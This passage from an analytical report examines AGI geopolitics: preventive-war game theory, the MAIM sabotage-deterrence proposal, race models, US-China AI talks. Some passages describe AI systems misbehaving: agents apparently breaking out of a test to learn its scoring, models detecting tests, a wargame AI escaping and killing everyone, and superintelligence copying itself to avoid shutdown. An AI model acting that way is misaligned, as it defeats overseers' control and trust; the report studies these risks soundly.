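AGI would probably belong to a company at first. According to Segal, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. AI companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. Companies could cut weaker countries off from AI in a dispute over taxes or regulation, and a company with superintelligence might be able to launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons.

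Short timelines strengthen AI companies because laws take years to pass. If a company went from AGI to superintelligence in six months, its government might learn about it too late to write any rules. Over fifteen years, governments could hire experts, pass laws and build their own data centres.

But companies depend on states for electricity, courts, protection from spies and permission to trade. Within days of the November rule, bankers were reconsidering plans to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, which rents computing power to ByteDance. States also depend on companies. In a quarrel with Anthropic over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

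A company seems unlikely to rule in place of its government, because the government could seize its data centres well before the company became that strong. More plausibly, the company would have great influence over how its government used AGI. Chinese companies are less able to gain such influence because, as Segal notes, the Communist Party is clearly in command.

### Which policies pay under both timelines?

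Stokes recommends that Washington balance its near-term and long-term bets. The table sorts policies by when they would bring benefits, mostly from the American point of view.

| Policy | AGI in about 3 years | AGI in about 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Yes, urgently | Yes |
| Track AI capabilities and the world's stock of chips | Yes | Yes |
| Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats | Yes, especially if copying is easy | Yes |
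| Prepare support for people who lose their jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict chip sales and remote access | Yes, adds months to a lead | Doubtful, may strengthen Chinese chipmakers |
| Start a crash programme for superintelligence | Only if copying is hard | No |
| Restrict sales of chipmaking machines | Small extra benefit | Yes, while substitutes remain poor |
| Build nuclear plants, power lines and chip factories | Mostly too late | Yes |
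| Fund basic research and train engineers | Mostly too late | Yes |
| Middle powers: secure access to foreign AI | Yes | Yes, but with more alternatives |
| Middle powers: invest in skills and adoption | Small benefit | Yes |

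## Could a race to AGI leave every country worse off?

Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a false belief that AGI will bring a decisive advantage could cause a conflict. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by pointing to weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A disarming first strike may be technically impossible, but a government that fears a rival will soon be able to launch one might still attack first.

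A race to AGI could leave every country worse off in two ways. The race could lead to war, or the winner could build an AI it can't control.

### Why a weakening state might attack

In a 1995 article on the causes of war, James Fearon explained why a state might attack a rival that is getting stronger, even when both would prefer a deal. Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 1. The weakening state would win a war today with probability 0.5, but a later war with probability only 0.1. War costs it 0.2. Its choices are:

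fight now: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

wait: about 0.1

If it waits, it can expect about 0.1 because any later settlement will reflect its weakness. So it fights.

A deal could leave both states better off. If the rising state would also lose 0.2 by fighting, it can expect only 0.3 from a war. It could promise its rival 0.4 permanently and keep 0.6. But once it has a 90% chance of winning a war, it has little reason to keep the promise, and no court can force it to. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

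A state is better off attacking now if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than the losses from war. Here the chance falls by 0.4. If nuclear retaliation raised the losses to 0.6, attacking now would be worth −0.1 to the state, and it would wait.

A real government would not know whether its rival was about to pull ahead. Suppose it gives this a probability q and otherwise expects the balance to stay at 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.5 − 0.4q. War is worth 0.3, because fighting takes 0.2 from each side, so the state attacks if q is above one half. If the rival was not about to pull ahead, both states end up with 0.3 when each would have had 0.5 without a war.

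The two sides may also disagree about who is stronger now. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a secret cyberattack could leave one side weaker than it realises. If each side thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and would lose 0.2 from the war whoever wins, each expects 0.55 from fighting. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no division of it will satisfy both.

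### How common is preventive war?

States have gone to war because they feared a rival's growth, but most shifts in power pass without a preventive war. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war between them. China's economy grew from about an eighth the size of America's in 2000 to almost two-thirds in 2024, and neither country attacked the other.

Attacks on weapons programmes are the closest parallel to an attack on an AI project. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries they attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither went ahead.

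Most historical shifts in power were also slow. If a state's chance of winning a war falls by two percentage points a year, no single year's decline is worth fighting over, and the rising state can make small concessions along the way. An intelligence explosion might compress the whole decline into months, so the historical record is less reassuring about a sudden breakthrough than about ordinary growth.

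Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not destroy a rival's AI programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to risk nuclear war over activity that looks like ordinary computing. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

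It seems very unlikely, with a chance of perhaps 1 or 2 percent, that the United States or China will start a war before 2032 to stop the other's AI programme. A race could more plausibly contribute to a war that starts over something else. Much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan, for example, so a race would raise the stakes in any crisis there.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is much cheaper than war, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of it to keep the peace. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

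In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly spoiling training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state expects this response, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

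Fearon's numbers show why sabotage is tempting. Suppose it costs 0.05 and has a 50 percent chance of keeping the balance at 0.5. If it fails, the balance still falls to 0.1:

sabotage: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.25

That is better than the 0.1 from waiting, even when war would do far too much harm to be worthwhile. But sabotage might itself lead to nuclear war. If the harm from such a war would be ten times the value of what is in dispute, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of escalation is below about 1.5 percent.

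RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published a critique of the proposal the same year. Their main objection is that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, so a state that holds its fire is safe. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack before a rival has done anything violent, which rewards striking early because a state that waits too long may lose its chance. The researchers also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a large AI project, particularly one spread over many sites.

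In reply to such criticisms, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states can watch for a fairly specific danger sign, the full automation of AI research, and that imperfect sabotage can still deter. They also think the alternatives are worse.

The reply is more convincing about covert sabotage than about open attacks. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran replaced the machines and later built more. A similar attack on a training run might delay the leader by several months, which could erase a lead of about that length.

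The danger sign could be hard to spot. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, was very uncertain how much the company's progress had sped up this autumn. A foreign government would need good spies to learn as much as METR did.

Mueller groups the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three strategies. A state can protect its data centres so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation, or share enough information or technology with rivals that they have less reason to attack. These strategies can conflict. For example, hiding a data centre protects it from missiles but makes rivals more suspicious of what it contains. Threats of retaliation do little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace.

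### What models and wargames can show

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and every precaution slows it down. The first team to finish wins, but the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster for everyone. The danger rises when there are more teams or more hostility between them. Surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to drop another precaution.

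A geopolitical model from December 2025 describes what superpowers and weaker states would do without international coordination. It is based on the assumptions that access to AI outweighs every other source of power, and that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Under these assumptions, the superpowers race with heavy state support, and either one gains a decisive advantage, AI escapes control, or a state that is falling behind starts a major war.

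In this model, war is most likely when rivals can see or predict the leader's progress, because they can tell when they are running out of time. Secrecy makes war less likely but leaves the other two outcomes possible.

Middle powers have little influence on these outcomes. They can ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy named the "Vassal's Wager" in the model. It succeeds only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. If the chances are 60, 80 and 90 percent, each conditional on the earlier ones, the strategy has about a 43 percent chance of succeeding. Even then, the ally depends entirely on its patron's goodwill.

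The model's conclusions follow fairly directly from the assumptions that are most in doubt. Earlier sections estimated that, if AGI arrives by 2031, there is about a one in three chance that AI research accelerates until AI is far beyond the best humans, and they described several ways a rival could catch up. The model offers little insight into what happens if AI progress levels off, though the paper warns that even weaker AI could undermine nuclear deterrence or concentrate power within a country.

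Wargames let people make the decisions in a simulated race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of the game Intelligence Rising with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. In the game's version of 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator raised the odds that China would invade Taiwan. Neither side spent anything on AI safety. In 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

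The game's designers believe that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is likely to be dangerous. They built both beliefs into the rules, so a catastrophe in the game is not evidence that one is likely in reality. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, told TIME that he wanted players to feel how fast things could go wrong.

The players' choices are more informative than the ending. People who knew a lot about the subject still neglected safety once they believed coming second would be terrible. But 12 people playing for an afternoon with no lives at stake are a small and unusual sample. Real companies have sometimes behaved better, as when OpenAI cut back work on its Astra model in August 2026. The game's link between chips and Taiwan has also not appeared so far. Xi Jinping still met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after the United States tightened its chip controls on 16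 November.

The US government has run exercises too. Jake Sullivan told TIME that, starting in 2022, he brought officials from several departments to the White House Situation Room, where they played American and Chinese strategies against each other. The results are secret, so people outside government can't use them to judge the risks.

### A race with no winner

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the winner of a race could control what it builds, and think that racing makes control less likely.

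Their worry starts with how companies train AI. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does, but many goals can produce the same behaviour during training. A system with the goal of helping people and one with only the goal of scoring highly may be impossible to tell apart until someone uses them in a new situation. Some frontier models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes tests less reliable.

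A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after being switched off. It might therefore copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. According to Rendall and colleagues, the only chance to stop it might be before it became superintelligent.

AI systems already break rules in ways their makers do not expect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. One of the most experienced AI companies failed to contain its own agents, although what they did was far from an attempt to take over the world.

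Fearon objects that if superintelligence is by hypothesis inconceivable, nobody can usefully define it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. People could not conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. That answers Fearon's objection but does not show that loss of control is likely. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large existential risk or that it is no risk at all.

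Racing adds to the danger because safety work takes time and staff that could go into a faster model, and because secrecy keeps researchers from checking each other's work. It also gives more influence to the least careful group. Suppose ten groups could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

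1 − 0.95^10 = 40 percent

Whether two governments should race depends on how bad they think losing control of AGI would be. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a government, a rival's victory is worth 0, and losing control is worth −D to both. Suppose also that the chance of losing control is 5 percent if both are careful, 15 percent if one races, and 20 percent if both race. If neither loses control, a government that races against a careful rival has an 80 percent chance of winning, and governments that make the same choice each have a 50 percent chance. The table shows one government's expected payoff.

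| Cost of losing control (D) | Both careful | It races, rival is careful | It is careful, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.23 | −0.07 | −0.58 | −0.60 |

If D is 1, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been careful. If D is 3, each prefers to be careful if the other is careful, and to race if the other races. If D is 5, each does better by being careful whatever the other does, although only slightly better if the other races.

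In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the AI race resembles the middle case, which they call a trust dilemma. Both governments would choose caution if each were confident that the other would too. That is much easier to fix than a prisoner's dilemma, because inspections or even good information might be enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials will reason as in the first case or worse. During the Cold War some Americans said "better dead than Red", and officials with that attitude might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

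In an early example in this report, the leading state had an 80 percent chance of controlling its AI. That still seems reasonable for AGI near human level, but for a superintelligence built in a rush, 60 percent is at least as defensible. Adding control as a sixth condition of the near-term argument would lower the chance that the whole argument holds from about 11 percent to about 9 percent if the chance of control is 80 percent, and to 6 or 7 percent if it is 60 percent.

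### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner sees the same danger but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if the United States is well ahead, it can use part of its lead to make AI safe. A country a year ahead can stop for six months and still finish first, but one a week ahead can't stop at all. A strong lead might also persuade China to accept international safety rules. And if superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, who builds it matters a great deal.

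The arithmetic is right, but a government that has time to work on safety may not use it that way. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack first, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation that causes only acceptable harm. They also doubt the Trump administration cares much about alignment, and warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

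Some evidence suggests that a lead makes cooperation easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Sullivan also thinks trying to win is compatible with safety, since in his view the point of winning is to have AI that works for people.

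Dario Amodei's emphasis has changed. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly while restricting its rivals' chips. According to Transformer's summary of the plan, authoritarian countries would get a share of AI's economic benefits if they became democratic, and would face a stronger AI-equipped military if they did not. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

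The essay's proposal is compatible with keeping a lead over China, because American companies could all slow down a little and stay ahead. But their lead is about six months, which limits how long they could go slower. Coordinating the pace is also harder than admitting evaluators, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others.

Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race would shorten this period and give everyone similar expectations. AGI itself might then help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

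If uncertainty brings a 1 percent chance of war each year, shortening the uncertain period from ten years to three would cut the total risk of war from about 10 percent to 3 percent. But if hurrying raised the chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 15 percent, it would do more harm than good. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks that competition already leads companies to cut corners and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves.

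Kreps's argument depends on transparency at least as much as on speed, and races tend to encourage secrecy. Transparency could also backfire. In the Armstrong model, it leads teams that are slightly behind to take more risks, and in the December 2025 model, it lets a losing state see when to attack. Transparency is most likely to help when it shows that nobody is close to a decisive advantage, or when it comes with limits that each side can check.

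### Who promoted the race story?

AI companies have often used the idea of a race with China to ask for money or lighter regulation, and Transformer has collected examples. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned, on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan.

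Alexandr Wang has expressed very different views of the race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-authored the sabotage proposal. By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer, and he published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

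The Transformer article summarises research that its author co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same research, so their agreement is not independent support. The examples show that companies benefited from the story and spread it widely, but not that it is false. American fears of losing an AI race also grew before most of this lobbying, after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

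China's actions are better evidence against the story. Its government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. In its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, the government says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. It also seems to expect a long contest, as discussed in the previous section.

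The American government is not consistently racing to AGI either. Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's AI plan, told TIME that most of his colleagues thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely. When officials speak of winning, they often mean getting the world to buy American chips and software.

Talk of a race could still start one that neither government had planned, if each cites the other's words as a reason to hurry. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening claim about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

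### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led the talks. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue.

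China calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American name refers to AI in general, not just superintelligence.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. An incident channel could help. If an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But the governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who will respond.

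After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's agreement with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

VOA points out that the new agreement does not appear in any of the written statements from the meeting. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a new target every twenty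 seconds takes part in each decision but has little time to question the machine's recommendation.

So far the talks address misunderstanding much more than the commitment problem. A government can use a hotline to explain an accident, but a hotline gives a weaker rival no assurance that the leading country won't use a decisive advantage later. That assurance would require limits that outsiders could verify, or benefits that the leading country couldn't take back. Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

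Verification is difficult because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest a narrower goal, in which leading states and companies would form a kind of cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies that complied would get access to government contracts, and those that refused might lose markets. The scheme would not stop a race in civilian AI, which could still produce AGI.

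Sharing safety research requires less trust. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because the theft or accidental launch of a Soviet weapon could have harmed Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control. Some of these methods might also make a rival's AI more useful, so governments would have to choose which ones to share.

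The United States and China scheduled the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A modest but useful result would be for the two governments to agree on a definition of an AI incident and each name an official to receive reports of one.
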